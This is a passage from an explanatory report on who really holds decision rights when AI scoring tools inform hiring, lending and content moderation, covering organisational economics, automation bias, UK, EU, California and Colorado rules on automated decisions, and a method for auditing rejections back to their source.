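# Who Decides When AI Recommends: Mapping and Auditing Decision Rights in Hiring, Lending and Moderation

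## What a decision right is and how a recommendation can take it over

A decision right is the recognised power to settle a given question in an organisation, such as whether an employer rejects an applicant, a bank grants a loan or a platform suspends an account. Organisations that use AI to score, rank or flag people usually leave this power with their staff, at least on paper, but the staff may not exercise it in practice. Most of the concepts for determining whether they do come from economics, engineering and psychology, and predate current AI tools.

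Suppose a recruiter has 400 applications for one post. A tool scores each application and lists the highest scores first. Under company policy, the recruiter decides whom to interview. The recruiter opens the top thirty, picks eight and closes the vacancy, and the software then sends everybody else a rejection. The recruiter chose among the thirty, but the other 370 were rejected because of their place in the list, without anybody considering them. The company's records may well still show the recruiter's name against every rejection.

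The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, found much the same arrangement when it questioned employers during 2025. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that employers generally required hiring managers to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and to select manually the candidates who went forward. The employers argued that this made human involvement meaningful. But the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. For those candidates, managers rubber-stamped the score or did nothing.

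According to the ICO's *Introduction* to the same findings, the regulator contacted 37 employers, and most considered it unlikely that the rules on automated decisions applied to their tools. The regulator concluded that 16 of the 37 were probably making automated decisions about candidates. This is fair evidence that an employer can misjudge whether its own hiring decisions are automated. It doesn't show how common the practice is in the economy, because the regulator had sought out employers that used such tools.

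### Rights, knowledge and the four steps of a decision

The economists Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, define a decision right as "the right to decide on and to take an action". They use "power" to mean that the holder's decision will take effect. Calling it a "right" does not imply moral approval.

Jensen and Meckling are mainly concerned with where decision rights should sit. Decisions improve when the person with the right also has the relevant knowledge. An organisation can achieve this by giving that person the knowledge or by giving the right to someone who already has it. Transferring knowledge is harder than it seems. Jensen and Meckling count knowledge as transferred only when the recipient understands it well enough to act on it, and they point out that buying a physics book does not teach the buyer physics. Knowledge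 of particular circumstances is especially hard to summarise.

A score is meant to convey knowledge quickly. But a recruiter who sees a 62 does not learn that the applicant spent two years caring for a parent, or that the tool failed to recognise a foreign qualification. The recruiter still holds the right to decide, but the knowledge needed to use it well stays in the application, which takes time to read.

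A decision also has parts, and different people can control them. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) splits the decision process into four steps. The table applies these steps to hiring.

| Step | Meaning | In hiring | How a tool can take it over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Generating proposals | Suggesting whom to interview | The tool ranks applicants and recruiters read only the top of the list |
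| Ratification | Choosing which proposals go ahead | Approving the shortlist and the rejections | The software rejects everyone below a set score, or a manager approves the list unread |
| Implementation | Carrying out the ratified decisions | Sending invitations and rejections | The software sends them |
| Monitoring | Measuring how well the decision-makers perform, and rewarding them | Checking who did well and whom the firm missed | The employer judges its recruiters by how closely they follow the scores |

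Fama and Jensen group initiation and implementation as "decision management", and ratification and monitoring as "decision control". They argue that where the people running a process do not bear most of the consequences, organisations survive by separating management from control, so that nobody has exclusive charge of both for the same decision. Auditors apply the same idea when they advise that a clerk who bills customers should not also record the payments.

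An employer can automate initiation and implementation while a person keeps real control, but problems start when it automates ratification too. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) describes a system that analyses an application, may score, rank or filter it, and may reject it before a human recruiter can review it if the score falls below a set threshold. The same system proposes, approves and carries out the rejection. People are left only with monitoring, which is weak here because a rejected applicant never produces a work record that could show the rejection was a mistake.

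Fama and Jensen had human managers in mind, who might enrich themselves at the owners' expense. A ranking tool has no such motive, but there is still a reason to separate management from control: an error in the score can be found only if somebody assesses the applicant without relying on the score. Fama and Jensen accept that small organisations can combine management and control in the same few people, provided that those people also bear the losses. This exception helps little here because software bears no losses.

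### Formal and real authority

Someone can hold the right to make a decision without controlling it in practice, even when no one breaks a rule. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide formal authority and effective control over what is decided real authority.

Their model has a principal, who holds the formal right, and an agent, who investigates possible projects and proposes one. The principal can investigate too, though this takes effort. If she succeeds, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the agent has proposed. If she learns nothing, she accepts the proposal, because some projects would do serious damage and she might pick one of them if she chose blindly. In that case the agent has real authority, and the principal is sensible to give it up.

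How often this happens depends on how much the principal checks. Let *E* be the probability that she informs herself, *e* the probability that the agent has found something to propose, and *B* her gain from her own best project. Let α, a number above 0 and up to 1, be the fraction of that gain she can expect from the agent's favourite. Her expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*),

where *g*(*E*) is the cost of checking, which rises ever more steeply. She goes on checking until a little more effort costs as much as it brings in:

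(1 − α*e*)*B* = *g*′(*E*).

The left side is the value of checking. It shrinks when the agent becomes more reliable (higher *e*) and when the agent's aims come closer to hers (higher α).

Suppose a screening tool takes the agent's place and, with invented numbers, the marginal cost of checking is *B* times *E*, so that *E* = 1 − α*e*. With a mediocre tool, for which α and *e* are both 0.5, the recruiter is informed in 75% of cases, and the tool's proposal goes through unexamined in (1 − *E*)*e*, or 12.5%. If both values rise to 0.9, the recruiter is informed in only 19% of cases and the tool settles about 73%. The recruiter checks less because the tool is better, so real authority moves to the tool even though the policy and formal authority stay the same. In this report, a move of this kind is called an authority shift.

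Several features of ordinary office life also reduce checking. In the model, the principal bears the whole gain or loss, whereas a recruiter who overlooks a good applicant will usually never hear of it, and people with a smaller stake check less. Aghion and Tirole show that overload has the same effect, since a superior with many agents to watch learns less about each proposal. Urgency does too. The sooner a decision must be made to be worthwhile, the more cursory the investigation, and a principal who trusts the agent enough approves without looking. The ICO's *Key findings* give an idea of the load in hiring. Employers used these tools mainly for graduate and early-career posts and for roles that attract many applicants, and one company received around 10,000 applications for 100 roles. At five minutes each, those applications would occupy one person for about 21 working weeks.

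The analogy between an employee and a tool fails on effort, which affects how an employer should judge the shift. In the model, an agent who expects less interference works harder to find good projects, which compensates for the loss of control. A screening tool does not work harder when the recruiter stops reading, so the employer gives up control in exchange for saved time and whatever accuracy the tool has.

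Aghion and Tirole also distinguish rubber-stamping from forbearance, where a superior leaves minor matters alone and steps in on important ones. An employer is closer to forbearance if it has knowingly left routine sifting to software and has checked what the software does. The employers who told the ICO that their managers were deciding had not chosen to leave sifting to software.

Control can also shift before approval, when the options are chosen and presented. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to AI decision support and argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs between them can acquire real authority even if managers keep formal sign-off. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams, makes the same point about whoever controls which alternatives people see. It also gives conditions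 for approval to be substantive: the approver can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override or escalate the decision. A recruiter who has one afternoon to review a ranked list of 400 names may have the legal right to override or escalate, but too little time to do any of these things in practice.

Office rules also affect whether a recommendation takes over a decision right. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) contrasts two arrangements that use the same software and identical output. In one, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In the other, the recommendations become default assignments, and employees must justify overriding them. Inspecting the software alone could not reveal which arrangement an organisation has.

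### What exactly is automated

Vendors and employers apply the term "decision support" to very different systems. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offer a finer description from engineering in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They divide automation by task: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and acting. Each type can range from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system may automate one task almost completely and another hardly at all.

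In hiring, software that transcribes interviews gathers information, and software that turns the transcript into a competency score analyses it. A rule that sends everyone above 70 to interview selects, and the automatic email acts. If the recruiter with 400 applications habitually reads only the first thirty names on a sorted list, the sorting effectively rules out everyone further down. The tool has then moved from analysis to selection without a change to its code, although the recruiter would still describe it as analysis and its designers probably would too. The ICO similarly observes that employers sometimes use tools to make decisions that developers explicitly designed the tools to support.

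Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes human activity rather than simply replacing part of it. The recruiter used to read applications and now picks from a list. A process map that keeps the old job title and the box marked "recruiter decides" will not show this change.

### Automation bias

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal defers because checking is not worth the effort. People also defer when checking would be worth it. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without adequately checking it against other evidence. People overlook problems that the system fails to flag, and they act on advice that is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates both forms with examples from aviation and monitoring work. Overlooking problems is the more worrying form in a ranked list, because nothing alerts the reviewer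 to a good applicant in 200th place.

The same report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants annotated data with the help of suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, and when they held a more favourable view of AI.

It is less certain how strongly this applies to professionals. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as judging whether an offender would commit another crime. Where domain experts did a task that matched their real work, three studies found much weaker evidence of bias, and all four studies that found none were of this kind. These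 studies are few, but they are reason not to assume that an experienced loan officer behaves like an online worker paid by the task. They are less reassuring about recruiters and low-ranked applicants, because the survey's explanation is that participants without an incentive to review recommendations properly do not do so, and a recruiter has little incentive to read the bottom of the list.

### Why agreement is ambiguous

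If an organisation's records show its reviewers following the system in 95% of cases, the reviewers may be deferring to it, or they and the system may both be good at the job and reach the same answer separately. The figure is equally consistent with both explanations. On a yes-or-no question, two judges who err independently and are each right about 97.4% of the time will agree in 95% of cases.

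Agreement rates are even harder to interpret when one outcome is much more common than the other. If a tool and a recruiter at the company with 10,000 applications for 100 roles each picked 100 applications at random, they would have one pick in common on average. They would still agree on about 98% of the applications, because both would reject nearly everyone. An employer could cite that figure as proof that the tool is sound, and a critic could cite it as proof that the recruiter defers to the tool, even though both selections were random.

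Counting disagreements can also mislead. Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by how often superiors overrule their agents, but they warn that an agent may never propose a favoured project that he knows will be rejected, so a superior who rarely overrules can still be powerful. Similarly, an AI tool's owner may have adjusted it to match what reviewers accept. Overrides, meaning human decisions that depart from the recommendation, would then be rare because the reviewers had shaped the system.

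*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes a more precise measure of automation bias, which Goddard and colleagues proposed in 2012. It counts the cases in which a person first judges correctly and then switches to the system's wrong answer, so it excludes plain agreement. But it requires a judgement made before the person sees the output, and a hiring manager who starts from a dashboard of scores never makes one. Unless somebody sets up a test to collect these judgements, the organisation has no record of what its staff would have decided alone.

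## Which decisions to examine and what the law counts as a human decision

Most large organisations use AI recommendations in more decisions than they can examine closely. A bank may use scores to approve loans, set credit limits, decide whom its collections team calls first and choose which customers see an advertisement. Finding out who really makes each of these decisions can take weeks, so the bank has to choose which to examine first. The law helps a little, because several jurisdictions attach duties to decisions that a machine makes or strongly influences. But their tests differ, so a decision that counts as human in one jurisdiction may not in another.

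### Choosing where to look

The best starting point is a list of things that can happen to people, such as a rejection, a higher interest rate or a suspension, along with the recommendations that feed into each. A list of AI products is a poorer start because it tends to miss the default sort order in an applicant database, or a cut-off somebody typed into a settings page years ago. The list of outcomes should include worse terms as well as refusals. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, an act on automated decisions that became law in May 2026, defines "adverse outcome" to include a price or other term bad enough to limit a person's access to a service.

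The effect on the person should weigh most in choosing which decisions to examine. Losing a job, a home, a main source of income or access to credit can set somebody back for years, so a decision that can cause such a loss should be included even if the organisation rarely makes it.

Volume matters partly because even a small error rate can affect many people. At the company with 10,000 applications for 100 roles, if 1% of the 9,900 rejections were mistakes, 99 people would have been wrongly rejected. High volume also leaves less time to check each case, so a long queue is a likely place for an authority shift.

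An organisation can formally reverse almost any decision, but the reversal helps the person affected only if they find out about the decision, know whom to complain to, and can still get what they lost. An applicant whom a tool wrongly rejects in March gains little from an apology in June if somebody else already has the job.

The table applies these considerations to an invented online marketplace that hires staff, lends money to its sellers and polices their listings.

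| Decision | What the person loses | Cases a year | How hard it is to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending a seller's account | Often the seller's main income | 6,000 | Appeals take nine days, and the lost sales do not come back |
| Rejecting job applicants at the first sift | A chance of a job | 20,000 | Almost impossible once somebody else has the post |
| Refusing a seller a loan | Working capital | 3,000 | The seller can reapply after six months |
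| Dismissing warehouse staff after a productivity flag | A job | 40 | Hard, and slow even when the worker wins |
| Removing a listing | Sales of one item | 400,000 | The seller can relist within a day |

Grading each column and multiplying the grades into a single risk score would be a mistake, because the number of listing removals could push them to the top although each does little harm. Suspensions and the first sift are better places to start, and there is a fair case for either. The dismissals need no place in the queue. There are only forty a year, so an auditor should read every file, which would take a week or two. Listing removals can wait, unless the marketplace suspends sellers after a certain number of them. In that case they are part of the suspension decision, and the auditor should examine them together.

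Legal coverage is a poor substitute for this exercise. The Colorado General Assembly left content moderation and fraud prevention out of its act, so the marketplace would probably have no duty under the act if it suspended a Colorado seller, even though the seller would lose the income.

### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

The legal tests for whether a person made a decision are easiest to compare on a single case. Every candidate for a post gets an interview. The hiring manager sees that an AI tool has given one candidate 58 out of 100, reads her work samples, interviews her for forty minutes and turns her down.

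In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets the main test. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

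Having somebody click "approve" on every case does not stop an employer's decisions from counting as "solely" automated under the EU data protection authorities' *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018). The guidelines require human oversight that is more than a token gesture, from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The manager with the work samples and the interview seems to qualify.

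The EU's Court of Justice complicated the question of what counts as a human decision with its December 2023 ruling in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused her application, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

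The court disagreed and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, only the lender would owe the applicant an explanation, and it would not understand the score as the agency did. In effect, the court considered who had real authority over the outcome, even though the lender had formal authority.

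The court set no threshold for how heavily a lender must rely on a score before it "draws strongly" on it. The facts of SCHUFA do suggest that an auditor should look at what happens to people with low scores, which an overall rate of agreement between scores and outcomes can hide. In the hiring case, the auditor should check how often candidates with scores like 58 get offers after the interview. If none do over several hundred interviews, the employer needs to explain why. There may be a good reason, since the tool and the interviewers could be noticing the same weaknesses independently. But if the managers are following the score, a vendor that supplies it could be making the decision under Article 22, just as SCHUFA was.

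### The UK's meaningful involvement test

The UK inherited Article 22 and has since replaced it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the organisation reached the decision by profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

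The act set a stricter standard for human involvement but made automation easier to justify. Unless an automated decision relies on sensitive data such as health records, an organisation no longer needs to fit it into one of the three exceptions in the old Article 22. The organisation must instead tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

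The manager's decision probably passes. A forty-minute interview gives the manager evidence that the score does not contain, and the manager can act on that evidence. The answer would change if the company required a score of 60 for any offer, because a candidate who scored 58 would then be rejected whatever the interview showed. It might also change if managers routinely wrote up the interview to fit the score, which is harder to detect from outside.

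### Oversight duties under the EU AI Act

Duties under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, depend mainly on what a system is for, and much less on who makes the final decision. Tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates are "high-risk", as are most tools that assess people's creditworthiness. A provider can avoid the label by showing that its system does not materially influence decisions, unless the system profiles people. A tool that scores candidates profiles them, so it would be high-risk even if the manager interviewed everybody and ignored the score.

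Article 14 requires the provider, usually the vendor, to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override a result, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, here the employer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer must also keep any of the system's automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and tell candidates that it is using the system to make or assist decisions about them.

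These duties were due to apply to hiring and credit tools from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. They will require an employer to ensure that a capable person is able to disagree with the tool. Neither article sets a test for whether that person ever does disagree, so that has to be established from evidence.

### California's three-part test

California's rules on automated decisions are part of its consumer privacy regulations, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares them with Colorado's and calls California's threshold relatively high. The rules cover a system only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means the business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement.

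Human involvement requires the reviewer to know how to interpret and use the output, to analyse it alongside anything else relevant to the case, and to have the power to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

Our manager clearly meets the requirement to look at other information, and also meets the authority requirement if the company has no minimum score. It is less certain that the manager meets the first requirement, to know how to interpret the score. A manager who does not know what the tool measures, or whether 58 is low for this post, does not meet it. An employer that relies on this test should therefore be able to show what it taught its managers about the score, and training slides that only explain where to click would not be enough.

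If all three parts are present, the tool is outside the rules, and the employer owes the candidate none of the notices or explanations the rules require. If any part is missing, the employer must give notice before using the tool and answer requests for information about how it reached the result. The employer must generally also offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human with the power to overturn the decision. But Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for tools that employers use solely to assess whether an applicant can do the job, provided that the tools work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. Small employers may be exempt, because the rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, one of which is annual revenue of about $28 million.

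California has a separate law for people who already have a job. SB 947, which applies from 1 July 2027, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss them. It would not help the rejected candidate, but it would matter if the manager had hired her and, a year later, wanted to dismiss her because of a productivity score.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's act comes closest to testing who has real authority, because its duties depend on how the output affects the decision. It covers technology that processes personal data to produce an output, such as a score or a ranking, that people use "to make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. Duties apply if the output "materially influences" a consequential decision in one of seven areas: education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services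 and benefits. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state's new rules expressly include both activities under financial services. Unlike California, Colorado does not exempt small organisations.

To materially influence a decision, an output must be more than a trivial factor in it ("non-de minimis" in the act's wording) and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking people, scoring them or limiting the options. The definition excludes incidental and clerical uses. It also excludes software that only summarises or organises information for a human reader, as long as the software produces no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the result.

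It is very hard to prove from outside whether a score affected an outcome, so the state's attorney general, who had to write rules to implement the act, shifted the burden of proof. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article for recruiters, quotes the rules that the attorney general adopted on 19 November 2026. Under Rule 6.2, the state presumes material influence if the tool produced a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the deployer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process", so a manager who has seen the score has triggered the presumption.

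Rule 6.3 includes an example close to our case. A hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score. The employer can probably rebut the presumption, but only with evidence of the manager's review. If the manager had hired the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer could not rebut it.

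Staney lists what the rules accept as evidence:

- The person deciding independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the tool's output.
- That person had the time reasonably necessary to do so.
- That person had the authority to carry out their own review, and the expertise to judge the subject.
- The employer made a decision that was not consistent with the output.

For the manager with the 58, the employer would want dated interview notes, comments on the work samples, a calendar entry showing the forty minutes, and a written policy that lets managers depart from the score. Few employers collect all of this. Staney, who has worked in recruitment for 20 years, cannot remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they had reached a decision. Companies tracked only how fast recruiters worked, and under these rules great speed could count against them, because seven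 seconds per candidate is hard to reconcile with an independent review.

The list's weakness is that most of it concerns how the manager worked, while the act's definition depends on whether the output affected the result. A manager can conduct a long and careful interview with the score of 58 in mind, hear hesitation as weakness, and write honest notes that support a rejection. That evidence would probably rebut the presumption even though the score had changed the outcome. A better test of influence would be to compare the manager's verdict with that of someone who hadn't seen the score.

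Evidence that managers disagree with the tool also needs careful interpretation. A few decisions against its advice show that managers can override it, but an employer could arrange a few in unimportant cases. On the other hand, an employer with an accurate tool and good managers may have hardly any disagreements to show.

Under California's test, a manager counts as involved only if they analyse the output, whereas in Colorado looking at the output triggers the presumption. An employer operating in both states can satisfy both tests by having managers record their own assessment before opening the score. This order is good practice, but neither test requires it.

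### Notices, reviews and deadlines in Colorado

Failing to rebut the presumption means only that the act covers the employer's use of the tool, not that the employer has broken the law. The act does not forbid covered tools, but it requires the employer to be open about them and to offer a second look.

Before using the tool, the employer must give candidates a clear notice, which can be a prominent public posting. If it then rejects someone, it has 30 days to send a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it, and an explanation of the person's rights. Although the act mentions only the tool's role, the employer can hardly describe that role accurately without explaining what the manager did. A useful notice would go beyond "We use AI to support our recruiters" and state that the tool scored the candidate's application at 58, that the manager saw this score before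 interviewing her, and that the manager could have made an offer regardless. For lenders, a notice they already owe under federal credit law can serve the same purpose if it also meets Colorado's requirements.

According to Staney, the adopted rules give the employer 15 days to answer the candidate's request for more information. If she asks for a human review, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and complete the review within 45. AI "may not assist" in that review.

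The act also defines what this later review involves. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand what the output is for, its main limitations, the kinds of data that went into it and the principal factors behind it. In our case, the primary evidence would be the work samples and the interview notes. A reviewer who had only the score and the manager's one-line reason could not meet this standard, so an employer that keeps poor interview notes will have trouble again when the candidate asks for a review.

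Employers have to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and PYMNTS reports that the rules spell out when companies may decline. This limit will matter most in high-volume hiring. An employer that rejects 9,900 people could receive hundreds of requests, and it may well argue that it cannot reasonably review them all.

### Whether Colorado's rules are in force

The attorney general has adopted the rules, but they are not yet in force and were still not final when Staney wrote on 3 December 2026. The act applies to decisions from 1 January 2027.

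Enforcement is also on hold. The AI company xAI sued in April 2026, Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. The suit challenged the state's 2024 AI law, which the new act replaced before that law took effect. A court order in the case bars the state from enforcing the law until two weeks after the judge rules. This delays enforcement for an unknown time but does not change the act's starting date, and employers would need records made at the time of the decision to rebut the presumption.

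Enforcement may be light even after the hold ends. Only the attorney general can act on violations, and rejected candidates gain no new right to sue. If the attorney general thinks a company can fix a violation, the company normally gets 60 days to do so, although knowing or repeat violators can lose that chance. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for this work in the 2026–27 financial year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. A lack of enforcement actions is therefore poor evidence that an organisation complies.

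### The dispute over the threshold

Business groups opposed the presumption while the rules were still in draft. In the October draft, the presumption applied if the decision-maker had reviewed an output about the person and the output was consistent with the outcome. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected that this confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as the tool would trigger the presumption, so the rule "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it". The Chamber also argued that the rule would remove the incentive to have humans review anything.

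The point about correlation is sound, for the same reasons that agreement rates are hard to interpret, but it is a weaker objection to the adopted rules. As Staney describes them, the presumption now depends on whether the decision-maker saw the output, and disagreement with the tool counts as evidence in the employer's favour. The presumption is therefore wider than before, since it also applies to managers who went against the score. But employers still have an incentive to review, because a well-documented review is the main way to rebut the presumption.

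Crenshaw also asked the state to exempt tools that apply criteria set in advance by people, such as eligibility checks and cut-off rules, because they exercise no discretion. This argument is persuasive for a rule that nurses must hold a nursing licence, because somebody chose that requirement, understood it and can defend it. It is much less persuasive for a rule that rejects everyone who scores below 60 on a statistical model. A person chose the cut-off, but there may be nobody in the company who knows why a particular applicant scored 58.

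In its comments on the rules, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argued that the act's "non-de minimis factor" is a much lower threshold than California's, which requires a tool to replace or substantially replace human decision-making (CCIA, 2026). The group also warned of disruption to routine business and conflicting duties in different states. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups complained of a tight schedule and possible conflicts with existing laws, and the Chamber wanted at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the start of any obligations.

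Consumer groups, by contrast, wanted stronger rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in asking for them in written comments and at the public hearing on 26 October.

A high threshold such as California's leaves it largely to employers to judge whether their own managers are sufficiently involved, and the ICO's findings suggest that British employers often judged this wrongly in their own favour. Rejected applicants could not correct them because they did not know that a tool had scored them. A presumption puts the burden of proof on the party that holds the records. It also catches some employers whose managers really are deciding, and they must provide notices and some reviews, or keep the records needed to avoid both. That could be expensive for a firm with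 many thousands of applicants, and the Chamber complained with some justice that the state had published no estimate of the cost. But if the threshold is too high, people can lose jobs and loans because of a score they never hear about, and the British evidence suggests that this is the more common error.

### Applicants who never reach the interview

The manager in our case interviewed every candidate, which few employers can do. Suppose that, of the recruiter's 400 applicants, the manager interviews only the top 30 and the software rejects the rest. Even excellent notes on those 30 don't cover the other 370, whom the employer rejected in a separate, earlier decision.

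For those 370, the answers change under almost every law. Nobody considered them, so the decision looks solely automated under the GDPR and lacks meaningful human involvement under UK law. In California it fails the test of human involvement because no reviewer analysed their scores or anything else about them. In Colorado the law may cover the employer even without the presumption, since a ranking that determines who gets an interview plainly affects the outcome. The answer is the same for both groups only under the EU AI Act, whose duties depend on the tool's purpose. An employer that asks its lawyers whether "the hiring decision" is human will therefore get an unreliable answer, so it has to ask about each stage that eliminates applicants.

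## Drawing the map: from the final outcome back to whoever settled it

An employer may have no list of the stages that eliminate applicants. Its process documents describe how applications should be handled, and they tend to leave out steps that nobody thought of as decisions. It is more reliable to start from an outcome, such as a rejection email, and work backwards to whatever caused it. This produces a map of decision points, the steps after which a person's outcome is different or harder to change.

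A hypothetical employer received 1,000 applications for five identical posts. A recruiter opened 100 of them, a manager interviewed 20 people, and five got offers. The employer believes its staff made every decision. This is true of the five offers, since the recruiter read all five applications and the manager met all five people. An auditor who began with the new hires would find nothing wrong. But the recruiter never opened 900 of the 995 rejected applications.

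### Tracing a rejection backwards

The auditor should begin by drawing about thirty rejections at random from the applicant database. Asking managers for typical cases works badly, because managers remember the people they interviewed. About 27 of the thirty will be applications that nobody opened.

For each case, the auditor looks for the immediate cause of the outcome. At this employer, the software emails a rejection whenever an application's status changes to "unsuccessful", so the auditor next finds out what changed the status. There were five causes. The manager rejected 15 people after interviewing them, and the recruiter rejected 80 after opening their applications. The software rejected 150 people who had ticked a box saying they had a career gap of more than a year, and another 420 who scored below 60. The last 330 scored 60 or more and were still waiting when the recruiter filled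 the posts and clicked "close vacancy", which marked every remaining application as unsuccessful.

Nobody looked at the application in 900 of the 995 rejections, or about 90%.

Each of the five causes is a decision point, but the auditor has to trace further back to find what brought each application there. The 330 were still waiting because the software had sorted the list by score and they ranked below hundredth. The scores came from a vendor's model, and somebody chose its settings. The auditor stops on reaching the people who made those choices or the moment the applicant applied.

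At every decision point, the auditor writes down six things:

- who formally owns the decision, according to policy or a job description
- what the system supplies, such as a score, an order or a draft reason
- what the person sees on the screen, and what takes an extra click to see
- what happens to the case if nobody acts
- who can reverse the result, and for how long
- who set the threshold or rule, and when

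Mapping what happens when nobody acts needs particular care, because staff rarely mention it. A recruiter can describe in detail how she judges an application without thinking of the ones she doesn't open.

The auditor also counts the cases that leave the process at each of the five decision points. Without these counts, the points look equally important, and three of them would appear on the employer's own flowchart as minor administrative steps.

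To find out who settled a case, the auditor asks who could have changed the result by choosing differently. For an applicant the manager interviewed, that is probably the manager. For an applicant with a career gap, nobody working on the vacancy made a choice, so the auditor traces the decision to whoever put the question on the form.

### What inventories and charts of roles miss

An inventory of AI systems is a poor guide to who settled a case, as well as to which decisions to examine. This employer's inventory would list the screening tool on a single line, with human oversight ticked, and would omit the career-gap question and the "close vacancy" button.

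*Project Zero for AI Governance*, a 2026 guide by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler for company lawyers and security officers, recommends mapping where AI makes decisions before listing where it exists. One of its examples is a customer support desk where one tool drafts replies, a model picks out high-priority customers and a bot pays refunds. An inventory may not list these as one system, but together they determine what each customer gets. The guide also warns that a committee reviewing a quarterly inventory "is governing a document".

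This advice is sensible, but it rests on the firm's impressions from a trade conference rather than data. It also relies heavily on technical evidence, such as records of prompts, outputs and the accounts that authorised an action. Those records are necessary, but they would not include what a recruiter noticed on a screen or what a team agreed in a meeting.

Charts of responsible roles have a different weakness. They record who has formal authority, which people seldom dispute, so an accurate chart can still name someone other than the person who settled the outcome. A Dutch police force provides a good example.

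Waardenburg (2021), in *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence*, followed the Dutch police as they introduced CAS, a system that predicts where and when crimes such as burglary will happen. Police managers decided where to send officers. Analysts, whom the police call intelligence officers, had the job of passing on the predictions and explaining them. The fieldwork lasted 31 months, according to the journal version of the study, *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (2022).

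At first the analysts copied everything into a weekly list, which managers found too long to use. The analysts then cut it from an average of 28 timeframes to five, and from 56 locations to two. They deleted predictions that made no sense to them, such as a burglary prediction when there had been no burglaries the week before. They tried to find out why CAS made particular predictions but could not. Eventually they developed their own advice from police databases, using an Excel-based tool with no predictive capacity, and used CAS only to check their own conclusions.

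The managers never noticed the change. The analysts presented their advice on one slide, without its source. The managers checked their phones during the presentation and then generally followed the advice. The head of the intelligence department thought it best not to let them choose the tools. Earlier, when the analysts were already deleting and editing predictions, the managers had credited a 47% fall in burglaries largely to the algorithm.

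An inventory would have listed CAS as informing the managers' decisions, and a chart of roles would have put the managers in charge. Tracing a patrol order backwards would have led to the slide, then to the analysts, and then to their spreadsheet. Real authority had passed from the managers to the analysts, not to the algorithm. Waardenburg studied the analysts at one police station, so the case cannot show how often this happens. It does show that an auditor who finds a manager approving everything should not assume that the AI is deciding.

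### Drawing how one decision feeds another

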